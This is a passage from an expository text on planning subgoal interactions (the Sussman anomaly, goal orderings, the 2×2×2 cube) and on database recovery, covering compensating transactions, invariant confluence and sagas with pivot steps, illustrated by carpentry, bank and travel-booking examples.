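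A plan is most rigid once someone has carried it out, because they can then add steps only at the end. The carpenter can insert "lay down a sheet" before "varnish" while her plan is still on paper, but once the varnish has dripped, she can only add "scrape the floor". Kambhampati and colleagues were writing about planning software and did not draw this conclusion, but it follows fairly directly from their argument. A carpenter who considers both the shelf and the floor before she starts can easily end up with a finished shelf and a clean floor, while one who first thinks about the floor when the shelf is done may be unable to get both. An agent can therefore plan the cleaning before it starts the task, even if it does the cleaning last.

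### The Sussman anomaly

The best-known example of subgoals interfering with each other involves three blocks and came up in the early 1970s with Gerald Sussman's planning program HACKER. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and C sits on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Each move takes one block with nothing on it and puts it on the table or on another such block. The table compares the shortest plan with the results of completing either subgoal by the quickest route and only then considering the other.

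| Move | Shortest plan | A on B first | B on C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | C to the table | B onto C |
| 2 | B onto C | A onto B | B to the table |
| 3 | A onto B | A to the table | C to the table |
| 4 | | B onto C | B onto C |
| 5 | | A onto B | A onto B |

A planner that starts by putting A on B has to take A off again to free B. One that starts by putting B on C has buried A under two blocks and has to take B off again to reach A. Either start raises the minimum from three moves to five. If a planner that put B on C first then puts A on B before restoring B on C, it needs seven. According to Tate (1975), HACKER would detect that it had broken a finished subgoal and try the reverse order. When it broke a subgoal there too, it would stop protecting subgoals and allow the violation.

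The shortest plan does achieve the subgoals one at a time, since B is on C after the second move and stays there. But B can be put onto C either with C on the table or with C still on A, and a planner whose only goal is to get B onto C has no reason to choose the first way, which is longer. This is why the definition of serializable requires that the agent can *always* go on to the next subgoal. It is not enough that the agent could go on from one lucky state, or that the carpenter could have used her own board.

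Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, attributed the difficulty to how people had divided up the goal. If the planner adds the subgoal of having the bottom block, C, on the table and achieves it first, it can build the tower from the bottom without undoing any subgoal it has already achieved. Similarly, a carpenter may find cleaning up much easier if she adds a small subgoal, such as clearing her bench, before she starts on the shelf.

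Later researchers studied how to find good subgoals as a topic in its own right. Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, measure a problem's difficulty by its width. If a problem has width $k$ and its description contains $N$ basic facts, a simple search can solve it by expanding at most $N^k$ states. Freeing a block has a width of at most 1, and putting one particular block on another has a width of at most 2, however many blocks there are. For problems with arbitrary towers as their goals, the width has no upper limit. To handle such problems, they use a sketch, a short set of rules that splits a problem into subproblems a program can solve greedily.

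### When the wrong order costs work and when it costs the goal

A bad order wastes two moves in the blocks example, but in other cases it wastes all of the agent's work. *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (Koehler and Hoffmann, 2000) defines a term for each case. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two goals, and consider all the reachable states in which the agent has just achieved $P$ while $Q$ is still false.

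$Q$ has a reasonable ordering before $P$ if the agent cannot achieve $Q$ from any of these states without destroying $P$ at least temporarily. For example, painting the wall behind a shelf comes before hanging the shelf in this sense. Someone who hangs the shelf first can still have both, but she has to take it down, paint the wall and hang the shelf again.

An ordering of $Q$ before $P$ is forced if the agent cannot achieve $Q$ from any of these states, even by destroying $P$. For example, if the carpenter wants her saw fence at 30 cm and a note of where it stood before, she has to write the note first, because sliding the fence erases the old setting. Every forced ordering is also reasonable, but some reasonable orderings are not forced.

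If $P$ is the task and $Q$ is the clean state, either ordering is a reason not to leave the cleaning until last. But cleaning last can be unsafe even when neither ordering holds, because both definitions require trouble in *every* state that the task may produce. In the carpenter's case, the clamp ended up behind the shelf, where he could reach it only by taking the shelf down. There is no reasonable ordering here, because the clamp might just as well have ended up on the bench, where cleaning last works. The same is true of the blocks. Koehler and Hoffmann's definition correctly puts B on C before A on B, but a planner that follows this order by the quickest route still needs five moves.

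Detecting either ordering is PSPACE-hard, so in general it is at least as hard as planning itself. Koehler and Hoffmann therefore developed a faster, polynomial-time test. It checks whether each action that would achieve $Q$ without destroying $P$ needs something that can never be true together with $P$. To put B on C, for example, a robot arm has to be holding B, and it can't hold B while A is standing on it. If every such action has a requirement that conflicts with $P$, then $Q$ should come first. The test misses some reasonable orderings, so an agent should not assume that $Q$ can wait just because the test doesn't put it first.

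They made no comparable effort to find forced orderings, because most of the benchmark domains available at the time had none. This is probably due in part to reversibility. Reversible actions cannot lead to dead ends, so where every action is reversible, a bad order adds work but never makes the goal unreachable. A benchmark of this kind is a poor test of whether a planner avoids lasting damage, because mistakes in it can always be undone.

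One policy is to treat finished work as untouchable. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this policy in *The Value of Goal Commitment in Planning*. They gave a planner a second form of each action that achieves a goal. Choosing this form commits the planner to not undoing the goal later in that plan. The planner can also choose the ordinary form and commit later. Commitment narrows the search, but it creates dead ends when the planner has to undo the goal temporarily to reach the others.

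The results depended heavily on the domain. In a Tetris benchmark, the planner solved 18 of 20 problems with the commitments and 11 without them. For some block-stacking problems, the commitments led it to plans with a fifth of the total action cost. In the GED benchmark, it solved none of the 20 problems with the commitments and all of them without. Across all 1,816 problems, it solved 1,521 with the commitments and 1,593 without them. Pozanco and colleagues apply commitments only to goals that are false at the start, so in the workshop they would protect the finished shelf but not the clean floor, and protecting the shelf would help the carpenter only if no clamp was stuck behind it.

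### Reversible moves without a safe order

The 2×2×2 version of Rubik's Cube shows that subgoals can interfere even if the agent can undo every action. Each turn moves four of the eight small cubes, and turning the same four the other way undoes it. Korf had a program search all 3,674,160 states and found that none is more than 11 moves from the solution, so there are no dead ends.

The natural subgoals are to put each cubie in its correct place, but they are non-serializable. Once five of the eight cubies are in place, only three are left. Any turn moves four, so it must displace at least one of the five. If the remaining three are wrong, the solver must therefore move cubies that were already in place, whatever order he chose. Korf observed that all the published solutions do this.

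*An analysis of conjunctive-goal planning*, a 1986 thesis from Virginia Tech, studies such interactions and explicitly assumes that all actions are reversible. It treats the states as a graph, in which the states that satisfy a subgoal form a subgraph. This subgraph may be disconnected even when the whole graph is connected. With five cubies fixed, each state is isolated in the subgraph because every turn leads to a state outside it. For cleanup, the relevant subgraph contains only the states in which the task's result is intact. Cleaning up last is safe if every state in which the task may end has a path within this subgraph to a clean state.

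It is also hard to tell how much work is left on the cube. Korf tested four ways of scoring progress, such as counting the cubies that are in the right place and correctly turned. None of the scores correlated positively with closeness to the solution. The states that scored nearest to the solved cube were further from it than the average state, which is 8.76 moves away. An agent that measures its cleanup by counting restored items could be misled in the same way.

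Korf's solution was to search for macros, fixed sequences of moves that disturb the finished cubies but put them back by the end and place one more. His program stores the macros in a table and applies one for each subgoal. In the worst case, the solution is as long as the shortest solution multiplied by the number of subgoals. Taking the shelf down to fetch the clamp is also the first half of a macro, and it does no harm if the carpenter is certain to hang the shelf again. A macro may not be acceptable when the result of the task has to stay in use throughout, as with a running server or a bridge.

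### Reversibility and serializability combined

Whether an agent can undo its actions is therefore a separate question from whether it can safely leave cleaning up until last, and all four combinations of answers occur.

| | Serializable subgoals | Non-serializable subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible actions** | Bolting a shelf together with borrowed clamps, then returning the clamps | Solving a 2×2×2 cube one cubie at a time |
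| **Irreversible actions** | Baking a cake, then wiping the counter | Swapping the values of two computer registers by copying |

An irreversible action doesn't prevent cleanup if the only things it changes for good are the task's result and things that nobody needs restored. Baking a cake is easy to misjudge because the cake can't be turned back into eggs and flour, so a check for reversibility would flag it. But the cook wants a cake and a clean counter, and she can wipe the counter without affecting the cake. An agent that asked permission before every irreversible step would interrupt her for no benefit.

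In his doctoral thesis, Tate (1975) treats the register swap as a typical interaction problem. Suppose that register X holds 5 and register Y holds 7, and a program has to exchange them using only instructions that copy one register into another. If it copies Y into X first, X correctly holds 7, but the 5 is gone and can't be copied into Y. If it copies X into Y first, it loses the 7. A third register solves the problem if the program copies X into it before doing anything else. A planner working only on X would leave out this copy, because it doesn't help get the 7 into X. In the Sussman anomaly, the planner also omits a preparatory step that its current subgoal does not need, but that omission adds two moves to the plan, while this one permanently destroys a value. Making the spare copy first prevents the loss, much like copying a file to tape before deleting it.

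Where a case belongs in the table depends on how someone describes it. Korf pointed out that even the cube has serializable subgoals if each subgoal is defined as being one move closer to the solution. He explained that such subgoals do not help, because nobody can tell whether a state meets one without searching the whole space or storing an enormous table. A division into task and cleanup is useful only if the agent can check it as it goes.

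### Goals that cannot hold together

Sometimes finishing the task and ending in the clean state are incompatible from the start. If the cook's flatmate wants his last two eggs left in the fridge and there are no others, no order of baking and tidying will give her the cake and leave him the eggs. No plan from the starting state reaches a cleanup target, so the cook has to give something up even though she has made no planning mistake.

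A conflict can involve more than two goals. Suppose the carpenter wants to put up the shelf and can fix it only with screws or glue, but her landlord wants no screw holes in the wall and no glue on it. She can achieve any two of these three goals, but not all of them. Eifler developed algorithms that find such minimal unsolvable subsets, which are sets of goals that an agent cannot achieve together but could if it dropped any one of them. A planning program can use these subsets to explain to a user why the plan leaves out a goal, by naming what the user would have to give up to get it. The restore constraint from the first section does not cover this case, because it makes an exception only where the goal logically rules out the earlier condition. With glue banned, "the shelf is up" and "the wall has no holes" conflict only because of the tools at hand, not because they contradict each other.

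A dead end differs from a real conflict because the agent could have achieved both goals, but did something that made this impossible. The sawn plank could be either, depending on what else was in the workshop. If the carpenter had a long enough board of her own, cutting the plank was an avoidable mistake. If the plank was the only piece long enough, she could never have had both the shelf and an intact plank. Both cases end with a shelf on the wall and a plank in two pieces, but before cutting, she should use her own board in the first case and find the plank's owner in the second.

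## When cleanup leaves other people's work intact

So far, only the carpenter has changed anything in the workshop. Once other people work there too, a late cleanup can do damage that an earlier one would not have done. For example, she might take back clamps that are by then holding a colleague's chair together. Database engineers deal with this problem constantly, because many users change the same records and some of those changes turn out to be mistakes. They have worked out fairly precisely which late corrections leave everyone else's work intact.

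Suppose that someone performs a mistaken action $T$ in a state $s$, that somebody else then performs an action $X$, and that the cleanup $C$ comes last. (The letters $T$ and $C$ stand for actions here, and no longer for goals.) Let $T(s)$ be the state that $T$ leads to from $s$. If $T$ achieved nothing worth keeping, the cleanup should lead to $X(s)$, the state that $X$ alone would have produced. It does so if $C$ reverses $T$ and also commutes with $X$, meaning that $C$ and $X$ give the same result in either order:

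$$C(X(T(s))) = X(C(T(s))) = X(s).$$

Swapping $C$ and $X$ gives the first equality, and $C$ then cancels $T$. If $C$ reverses $T$, the outcome is right only if the swap makes no difference in the state $T(s)$, though it may matter in other states. The same argument covers a task with a result worth keeping, if its side effect is a separate step. We then take $s$ to be the state with the result in place, and $T$ to be the side effect alone.

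### A mistaken credit

A bank account holds 100 euros. A clerk credits 50 euros to it by mistake and later debits the same amount. If the customer withdraws 30 euros in between, the balance goes from 150 to 120 and then to 70. It would also have been 70 without the mistake, so the correction has worked.

Now suppose the bank instead adds 10 per cent interest between the mistake and the correction. The balance goes from 150 to 165 and then to 115, although it should be 110. The customer keeps 5 euros of interest on money that was never hers, because adding a percentage does not commute with subtracting a fixed amount. The correct debit would have been 55, but the clerk can work that out only by checking what has happened to the account since the mistake.

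Suppose the customer withdraws 120 euros. The bank allows no overdrafts and pays out only because the balance is 150. Debiting the extra 50 euros then leaves the balance at minus 20. Without the mistake, the bank would have refused the withdrawal and the balance would still be 100. The customer is no poorer, since she has 120 euros in cash, but the bank has lent her 20 euros that it never agreed to lend. This withdrawal does not commute with the debit because the bank checks the balance first, and the withdrawal would have failed that check without the extra 50 euros. So whether a withdrawal commutes with the correction can depend on the amount and the balance.

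### Restoring a saved state or reversing the operation

The clerk could also correct the mistake by restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of the earlier state. Restoring it would set the balance back to 100.

| What happens in between | Without the mistake | After debiting 50 | After restoring the saved balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of 30 | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Interest of 10 per cent | 110 | 115 | 100 |
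| Withdrawal of 120 | 100 (refused) | −20 | 100 |

Restoring a snapshot leads to $s$ whatever has happened since, so the result is right only if $X(s) = s$, that is, if the other person's action would have changed nothing anyway. The last row looks like a success for the snapshot only because the model leaves out the cash. The customer has 120 euros in cash and a balance of 100, so the bank has lost 120.

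Restoring a snapshot of a smaller part of the state does less damage, but it can still overwrite other people's changes. Suppose two programs each add a record to a database, and both enter a key on the same page of its index. If one program fails and the database restores the old page, the other program's key disappears too. Deleting only the failed program's key avoids this, because deleting one key commutes with inserting a different one. Lomet's recovery method in *MLR* uses such higher-level reversals instead of restoring earlier low-level states. This lets the system replace a strict lock with a looser one as soon as a small step has finished, so other users wait less. Colombo and Pace point out that deletion perfectly reverses insertion only in terms of which keys the index contains. The bits on the disk probably differ from what they were before the insertion.

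Whether an operation can be reversed safely also depends on the form of other people's actions. *Transaction Recovery*, a set of lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich, gives an example in which one program adds 100 to a value and a second program reads the new value and subtracts 100 from it. The first program then fails and the database rolls back its change, after which the second program writes its result. If the value started at 100, the second program reads 200 and writes 100, although alone it would have written 0. The result would have been correct if the second program had used the instruction "subtract 100", which commutes with the rollback, instead of "set the value to 100".

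A more careful way to use a snapshot is to restore it and then repeat everyone else's actions. In theory this always leads to $X(s)$, so the bank gets 70 and 110 in the first two cases. But it requires a record of what everyone did and the ability to repeat all of it. This fails for the withdrawal of 120, because on the second run the bank would refuse to pay out money that the customer has already taken.

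Sometimes the right cleanup is to do nothing. Suppose the carpenter moves the saw fence from 45 cm to 30 by mistake, and a colleague then sets it to 20 for his own cut. The fence is now where it would have been without her mistake, and moving it back to 45 would spoil his cut. When a later action wipes out the effect of an earlier one, the relation is called absorption. Brutschy, Dimitrov and colleagues (2017) use it together with commutativity to define correct behaviour for databases whose copies may temporarily differ.

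### When undoing one action means undoing many

Colombo and Pace describe two money transfers, one of 100 euros into account A and one of 90 euros from A to account B. If A cannot cover the 90 euros without the first transfer, undoing the first means undoing the second. If the owner of B has already spent the money, the bank has to reverse her payment too. Database engineers call this a cascading abort, in which one failure can undo the work of many people who had nothing to do with it.

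The usual protection is a form of prevention: hide a transaction's results until it commits, so that nobody can build on a result that may still disappear. This works well for transactions that take milliseconds. If a transaction takes days, everyone who needs the same records may have to wait that long. Hiding results also doesn't help with a mistake discovered after the transaction has committed. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) studied the alternative used in sagas, which is to let others use the results early and compensate if the transaction has to be withdrawn.

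In their account, a transaction depends on $T$ if it reads a value that $T$ wrote. Let $D$ be the set of transactions that depend on $T$, and let $C$ be the compensating transaction. The compensation is sound if the final state after $T$, $D$ and $C$ is one that $D$ alone could have produced from the same starting state. For the people whose transactions are in $D$, it is then as if $T$ had never happened. Korth and colleagues require that $C$ undo $T$ when no other transaction runs between them. The compensation is then sound if every operation in $D$ commutes with every operation in $C$. The proof applies the line of algebra above repeatedly, moving the operations of $C$ back past those of $D$ until they meet the operations of $T$ and cancel them.

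This guarantee requires each dependent program as a whole to commute with the compensation, not just the operations it recorded. For example, the account's history records the withdrawal of 120 euros as "subtract 120", which commutes with "subtract 50", so the correction looks safe from the history alone. But the program that made the withdrawal first checked the balance, and would have done something else if the check had failed. Korth and colleagues therefore treat a transaction as a program, not just as the list of operations it happened to perform.

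A mistake can also cause someone else's request to be refused. Suppose that 95 of the 100 seats on a flight are taken and a customer reserves the last 5. The airline turns away a party of three, and then the customer cancels. There are again 95 reservations, but without that customer there would have been 98. The cancellation frees the seats but doesn't undo the refusal, so the compensation is not sound.

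Many airlines would accept this outcome, since the flight is not overbooked. Korth and colleagues therefore also define weaker standards, which require only that the final state stand in some chosen relation to the one $D$ alone would have produced. One such relation is that a rule that would have held without $T$ still holds after the cleanup. Under the rule "no more than 100 reservations", the cancelled booking passes. Under the rule "no balance below zero", the account that received too much interest also passes, but the withdrawal of 120 euros still fails.

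### Which operations have to wait

Hiding every result until a transaction commits makes many people wait unnecessarily. Weihl (1989), in *The Impact of Recovery on Concurrency Control*, worked out which operations have to wait for an unfinished transaction. In his model, an operation includes the answer it received, so "withdraw 120, accepted" and "withdraw 120, refused" are different operations. He found that which operations have to wait depends on how the database handles aborted transactions.

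Under update in place, all transactions work on one current state, and the database undoes the changes of any that abort. Weihl models this undo as removing the aborted operations from the history. The remaining operations must still be valid with the answers they already received. A new operation $P$ can therefore run while the transaction that executed $Q$ is unfinished if, whenever $P$ can come directly after $Q$, swapping the two would not change their answers or the results of any later operations. Weihl calls this condition "$P$ right commutes backward with $Q$".

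The relation is not symmetric. If an empty account receives a deposit of 5 euros and its owner then withdraws 3, the withdrawal has to wait until the deposit commits, because it could not have come first. A deposit that follows a withdrawal need not wait, because it could have come before it. Two accepted withdrawals need not wait for each other, because an account that covered both in one order also covers them in the other.

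Under deferred update, each transaction works on a private copy, and the database applies its changes only when it commits. The two operations have to commute forward, which means that whenever each is possible on its own, both are possible one after the other, in either order and with the same result. A deposit and an accepted withdrawal meet this condition, but two accepted withdrawals do not. If an account holds 100 euros, withdrawals of 60 and 70 can each go through on a private copy, although the account cannot cover both.

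| New operation | Update in place | Deferred update |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal during an unfinished deposit | waits | goes ahead |
| Deposit during an unfinished withdrawal | goes ahead | goes ahead |
| Withdrawal during an unfinished withdrawal | waits only for the balance to cover it | waits |

Weihl proved that both conditions are exact for his standard of correctness, which requires the results of overlapping transactions to make sense in every order. A database that makes fewer pairs of operations wait will sometimes violate that standard.

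With update in place and Weihl's rule, the bank would not have paid out the 120 euros until the credit had committed. If the clerk had noticed the mistake by then, there would have been no overdraft. But the rule would also have delayed the withdrawal of 30 euros, which the account could cover without the credit, because Weihl's test does not use the current balance. He mentions a method by O'Neil that does. Neither method helps if the clerk notices the mistake a week after the credit has committed.

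### When merging afterwards is enough

Large databases keep copies of the same data on many servers. The servers can coordinate before each change, or each can accept changes on its own and merge them with the others' changes later. Coordination is slow over long distances. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) calculated that if servers in Virginia and Oregon coordinate every change to the same item, they can complete only about 12 changes to it per second. They also found a necessary and sufficient condition for servers to safely do without coordination.

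The condition depends on which rules the data must obey. Let $I$ be such a rule, called an invariant, for instance "no balance is below zero". Let $D_1 \sqcup D_2$ be the result of merging two states. Suppose that two servers start from a common state and reach $D_1$ and $D_2$ through transactions and merges, and that every state on the way obeys $I$. The transactions are invariant confluent with respect to $I$ if, for all such pairs,

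$$D_1 \sqcup D_2 \text{ obeys } I.$$

Bailis and colleagues proved that this is exactly the condition under which a database can guarantee four things at once. Every copy always satisfies the invariant. A server that can reach the data commits each transaction unless the transaction cancels itself or would break the invariant in the server's copy. Copies that can communicate eventually hold the same data. No transaction has to wait for another.

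If the transactions are invariant confluent, each server can check the invariant on its own copy and merge later, because merging valid states never produces an invalid one. If they are not, two series of transactions can each preserve the invariant on their own but break it together. If the connection between two servers fails while each is running one of these series, neither can detect what the other is doing, so both commit and the merged state is invalid. To avoid this, the database has to give up one of the guarantees.

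Deposits are invariant confluent with respect to the rule "no balance is below zero", since adding money to a valid balance cannot make it negative. Withdrawals are not, because if an account holds 100 euros and one server pays out 60 while another pays out 70, each server has a valid balance but the merged balance is minus 30. The bank can clean this up only by getting money back from someone, so it has to check withdrawals beforehand if it wants the rule to hold at all times.

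A small change to an operation can move it across this boundary. If two servers both give a new employee the number 5, the merged database breaks the rule that numbers are unique. If each server instead picks the next free number from its own range, the numbers can't clash. If one server deletes a department while another adds an employee to it, the merged database has an employee in a department that no longer exists. Bailis and colleagues show that deletion passes the test if it also deletes everyone in the department. Merging can then preserve every stated rule, but whoever added the employee still loses their work.

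Invariant confluence is less demanding than commutativity in other cases too. A report on the day's sales does not commute with a new sale, because the report's contents depend on which comes first. But if the only rule is that every sale in the report belongs to a known customer, the report and the sale can both go ahead without coordination. Someone who needs the report to include every sale up to five o'clock has to add that as a requirement. Bailis and colleagues warn that their test protects only the invariants someone has written down, and they recommend a stricter method for anyone unsure that the list is complete. The test's boundary is also exact only for a given merge procedure. They note that the procedure could include compensating actions, which would change what passes the test.

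Even operations that fail the test don't need coordination every time. In O'Neil's escrow method, five servers can split a $100 balance so that each can pay out up to $20 without contacting the others. They coordinate again only when a server runs out. The check still happens beforehand, but one check covers many withdrawals.

Bailis and colleagues applied their test to TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates a wholesale supplier's orders, payments and deliveries. Ten of its 12 invariants passed. The two that failed require order numbers to follow one another without gaps. In their prototype, a new order first gets a temporary number, and a single server assigns the real one just before the order commits. On eight servers, the prototype processed 640,000 orders per second, while a version with conventional locks levelled off at 40,000. On 200 servers, the prototype reached 12.7 million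 per second, about 25 times the best earlier result they knew of. They did not run the version with locks at that scale.

The speeds are from 2014 and depend on the hardware, but the sixteenfold difference on eight servers comes from a comparison within the same system. How far that difference applies to real tasks depends on how often they involve rules like the two that failed. Nine of the 14 other benchmark applications the researchers examined had no relevant rules, although they thought the specifications were probably incomplete.

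### Data designed to merge

Engineers can also choose operations that commute from the start. Conflict-free replicated data types are counters, sets and other structures whose copies can always be merged, in any order, with the same result. A bank could store each credit and debit as an entry with its own identifier and calculate the balance as their sum. To merge two copies, it keeps every entry that appears in either, so entries can arrive in any order and an entry that arrives twice counts once.

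A simpler database might store only the balance and keep whichever value was written last. If an account holds 100 euros and two servers pay out 30 and 20 at the same time, their copies read 70 and 80, and merging them loses one of the withdrawals. If each withdrawal is a separate entry, the merged balance is 50. Separate entries also let the clerk who credited 50 euros by mistake correct it at any time by adding a debit of 50, without erasing what anyone else has entered.

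The design does not restrict what the merged state can be. Bailis and colleagues point out that such a set can correctly combine everyone's additions and removals and still list an employee in two departments. Similarly, the account that paid out 60 and 70 euros ends at minus 30 on every server, so all the copies agree on a balance the bank wanted to rule out. Until the copies merge, a user may also see an old balance and act on it.

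It also limits which operations are available. "Set the balance to 70" does not commute with a credit, and neither does "add 10 per cent". The bank can avoid this by entering the interest as a fixed amount, which commutes with other credits and debits. But if it calculates the interest while the mistaken credit is still in the account, it enters 15 euros instead of 10, and after the clerk's correction the balance is 115 again.

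## When a substitute for the original state is good enough

The bank in the last section wanted a correction to produce exactly the state that would have existed without the mistake. Many cancellations need only a result that both sides accept. A traveller who cancels a hotel room and pays a 40-euro fee has less money than before she booked, and the hotel has a record of the cancellation, but both consider the matter settled. Database engineers came to rely on similar settlements because some of their transactions ran too long for stricter methods.

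### Why long transactions cannot hold their locks

Ordinary database transactions have atomicity and isolation. Atomicity is the rule from the first section that either all of a transaction's effects stand or none do. Isolation means that transactions running at the same time produce the same results as if they had run one after another in some order.

Databases usually achieve isolation with locks. A transaction locks each record it uses until it commits or aborts, and other transactions must wait to change that record. The locks also keep other transactions from using results that an abort could still undo, as discussed in the last section.

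Suppose a travel agency's booking takes three days because the customer wants time to decide and the airline is slow to answer. If the booking locks the hotel's count of free rooms until it finishes, nobody else can book a room there for three days. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes this as the basic problem with long-lived transactions, which significantly delay the shorter and more common ones. Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* adds that a shared lock on data spread across several machines adds a lot of overhead, and may be impossible to get if the network between them fails.

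Atomicity also wastes more work as transactions get longer. If each hour brings a 1 per cent chance of an abort, a three-day transaction has only a $0.99^{72}$ chance of finishing, about 48 per cent, and an abort in the last hour discards almost three days of work.

### How a saga runs

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, $T_1, \dots, T_n$, which they called a saga. Each step commits on its own and releases its locks immediately, so other transactions can run between steps. For each step $T_i$, a programmer writes a compensating transaction $C_i$. The database guarantees that either all the steps succeed or compensating transactions amend the partial run.

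Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, wrote out the rules formally. Most of them determine which transaction has to wait for which:

- $T_i$ can start only after $T_{i-1}$ has committed.
- If any step fails, the saga aborts.
- $C_i$ can start only if $T_i$ has committed and the saga has aborted, and in that case $C_i$ has to commit.
- $C_i$ also has to wait for $C_{i+1}$, if there is one to run.

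From these rules they proved that, once any step has committed, a finished saga has one of two histories:

$$T_1\, T_2 \cdots T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1 \cdots T_k\, C_k \cdots C_1 \quad (1 \le k < n).$$

Suppose $T_1$ books a hotel, $T_2$ hires a car and $T_3$ buys a flight. If the flight is sold out, $T_3$ aborts like any ordinary transaction and leaves nothing to compensate. Then $C_2$ cancels the car and $C_1$ cancels the hotel. This reverse order matters when a later step relied on an earlier one, for example if the hire firm was to deliver the car to the hotel.

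The last step has no compensation because the saga commits with it and cannot abort afterward. As in the bookshop example from the first section, the system then discards what the compensations would have needed. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham also describe a variant in which the last step, $T_n$, has a compensation and the saga can still abort after it.

### Going back, going forward and getting stuck

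Running the compensations is called backward recovery. Colombo and Pace contrast it with forward recovery, in which the system gets past the error and carries on. To do this in a saga, the system needs save points, which record how far the saga has got and whatever the program needs in order to resume. Suppose a saga of five steps has a save point after $T_2$ and the computer crashes during $T_4$. $T_3$ has already committed, but the program has lost its memory of it. The system compensates $T_3$ to get back to the save point and continues from there:

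$$T_1\, T_2\, T_3\, C_3\, T_3\, T_4\, T_5.$$

If the system sets a save point after every step, it has nothing to compensate after a crash and can repeat the interrupted step. This works after a power cut but not when the flight is sold out, because every retry will fail.

If a compensation fails, the saga is stuck. For example, if $C_2$ cannot cancel the car, $C_1$ never runs, and the saga matches neither of the permitted histories. Formal models tend either to treat this as a catastrophe that ends the whole process or to assume that it can't happen. *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems* (Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava, 2001) takes the second approach, assuming that a compensation will succeed if the system retries it persistently.

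That is a strong assumption. It is reasonable if the hire firm's website is down for an hour, but not if the firm has gone bankrupt. A person then has to discover the problem and sort it out. arc42's *saga pattern*, part of a guide for software architects, recommends a time limit for each step and an alarm based on the age of the oldest unfinished saga.

Time limits cause another problem, because a step that seems to have failed may only be late. The agency requests a payment of 200 euros, gets no reply in time and sends a refund. Then the charge goes through after the refund. The payment system has to recognise that the two belong together, whichever arrives first. arc42 suggests testing for this by deliberately delivering a compensation before the step it compensates.

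### What other people see in the meantime

Each step of a saga is still atomic and isolated, but the saga as a whole is neither. Other people can see the hotel booking as soon as $T_1$ commits, and they may act on it long before $C_1$ cancels it.

The Microsoft blog post *Why I hate the phrase “Long Running Transactions”…* (2004) follows a trip to Europe through such a chain. The booking takes a London hotel over an occupancy threshold, so the hotel increases its staff and orders more food from a greengrocer. If the traveller cancels, her compensation frees the room but doesn't reverse the food order. By the standard of the last section, the compensation isn't sound, because the hotel has done things it would not have done without her booking.

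A substitute state is easiest to defend when the people who have to live with it have accepted its terms beforehand. The hotel did this when it offered rooms that guests can cancel for 40 euros. It presumably knows roughly what a cancellation costs on average, and it can decide for itself whether to send the food back or find another guest to eat it. Neither the traveller nor her agency needs to know about the greengrocer. He may lose an order and accepted nothing from the traveller, but he presumably has his own terms with the hotel.

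The final state need not equal the first one, even if nobody else acts. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham define a compensation as undoing a step "from a semantic point of view", which means in terms of the step's purpose. The database can't check whether a compensation does this, only whether $C_1$ has committed. If a programmer writes a $C_1$ that sends the hotel an apology but doesn't cancel the room, the saga aborts correctly by every rule above and the traveller still has to pay for the room. The guarantee therefore depends on the programmer's judgment of what each compensation must do to put things right.

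### Compensatable steps, retriable steps and the pivot

The original definition of sagas also assumes that every step before the last has a compensation. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham observe that many steps have none. Even more steps combine a change to records that can be compensated with an action in the world that can't be undone, such as sending a message.

Researchers worked on this problem for groups of databases with separate owners, such as an airline, a hotel and a bank. The standard way to make several databases commit together is two-phase commit. A coordinator first requests a guarantee from each database that it can commit, then sends the instruction to commit once it has every guarantee. Zhang and colleagues explain that this suits such groups poorly because some databases cannot give this guarantee, and those that can may have to wait a long time for the coordinator's instruction.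 *A transaction model for multidatabase systems* (Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues, 1992) therefore bases recovery on compensation and retrying instead, which removes this wait.

In this approach each step belongs to one of three types. A step is compensatable if a later transaction can semantically undo its effects. It is retriable if it is certain to commit after finitely many attempts, from any consistent state of the database. A pivot is a step that is neither. Zhang and colleagues give the example of buying a non-refundable plane ticket. The buyer can't get her money back, and she can't be sure that trying again will get her a ticket, because one may never become available.

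The type of a step often depends on the rules that the data must obey. A bank account usually has a lower limit but no upper limit. A deposit is therefore retriable and a withdrawal is not. With compensation it is the other way round. The bank can compensate a withdrawal by paying the money back in, but it may be unable to take back a deposit, because the owner may have spent the money by then. (If nobody could do anything in between that fails to commute with the compensation, both would be compensatable.)

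This makes the order of a transfer important. If the bank withdraws 100 euros from account A first, it can then repeat the deposit into account B until it goes through. If A can't cover the amount, no money has moved yet. If the bank starts with the deposit, it may find that A is empty and that the owner of B has already spent the 100 euros. With the withdrawal first, the transfer has no pivot, though the bank must make sure that repeating the deposit never credits B twice.

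The system generally runs the compensatable steps first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. If any step up to and including the pivot fails, the system compensates for the steps it has completed. Once the pivot has committed, the system can't go back, but it doesn't need to, because the remaining steps will eventually succeed. According to Zhang and colleagues, Mehrotra and colleagues showed that this kind of recovery works for transactions with at most one pivot.

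| | Certain to succeed if retried | May fail for good |
|---|---|---|
| **Can be compensated** | Either side of the pivot: blocking out the dates in one's own calendar | Before the pivot: booking a hotel that allows cancellation |
| **Cannot be compensated** | After the pivot: emailing friends that the trip is on | The pivot: buying a non-refundable ticket |

The email is probably the step people most often put in the wrong place, because it is quick and seems harmless. arc42 lists it among typical sequencing errors, along with paying out money. An email sent before the pivot may announce a trip that never happens.

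### A ticket for 400 and a room for 40

A traveller needs a flight and a hotel room, and each is useless to her without the other. The ticket costs 400 euros and is non-refundable. She can cancel the room for 40 euros. The hotel booking fails with probability 0.2 and the ticket purchase with probability 0.1.

If she has bought the ticket first, she loses 400 euros whenever the hotel is full, which is $0.2 \times 400 = 80$ euros on average. If she has booked the room first, she loses 40 euros whenever she can't get the ticket, which is $0.1 \times 40 = 4$ euros on average. These averages assume that the first booking went through. If we include the cases where it fails and she loses nothing, they fall to 72 and 3.20 euros.

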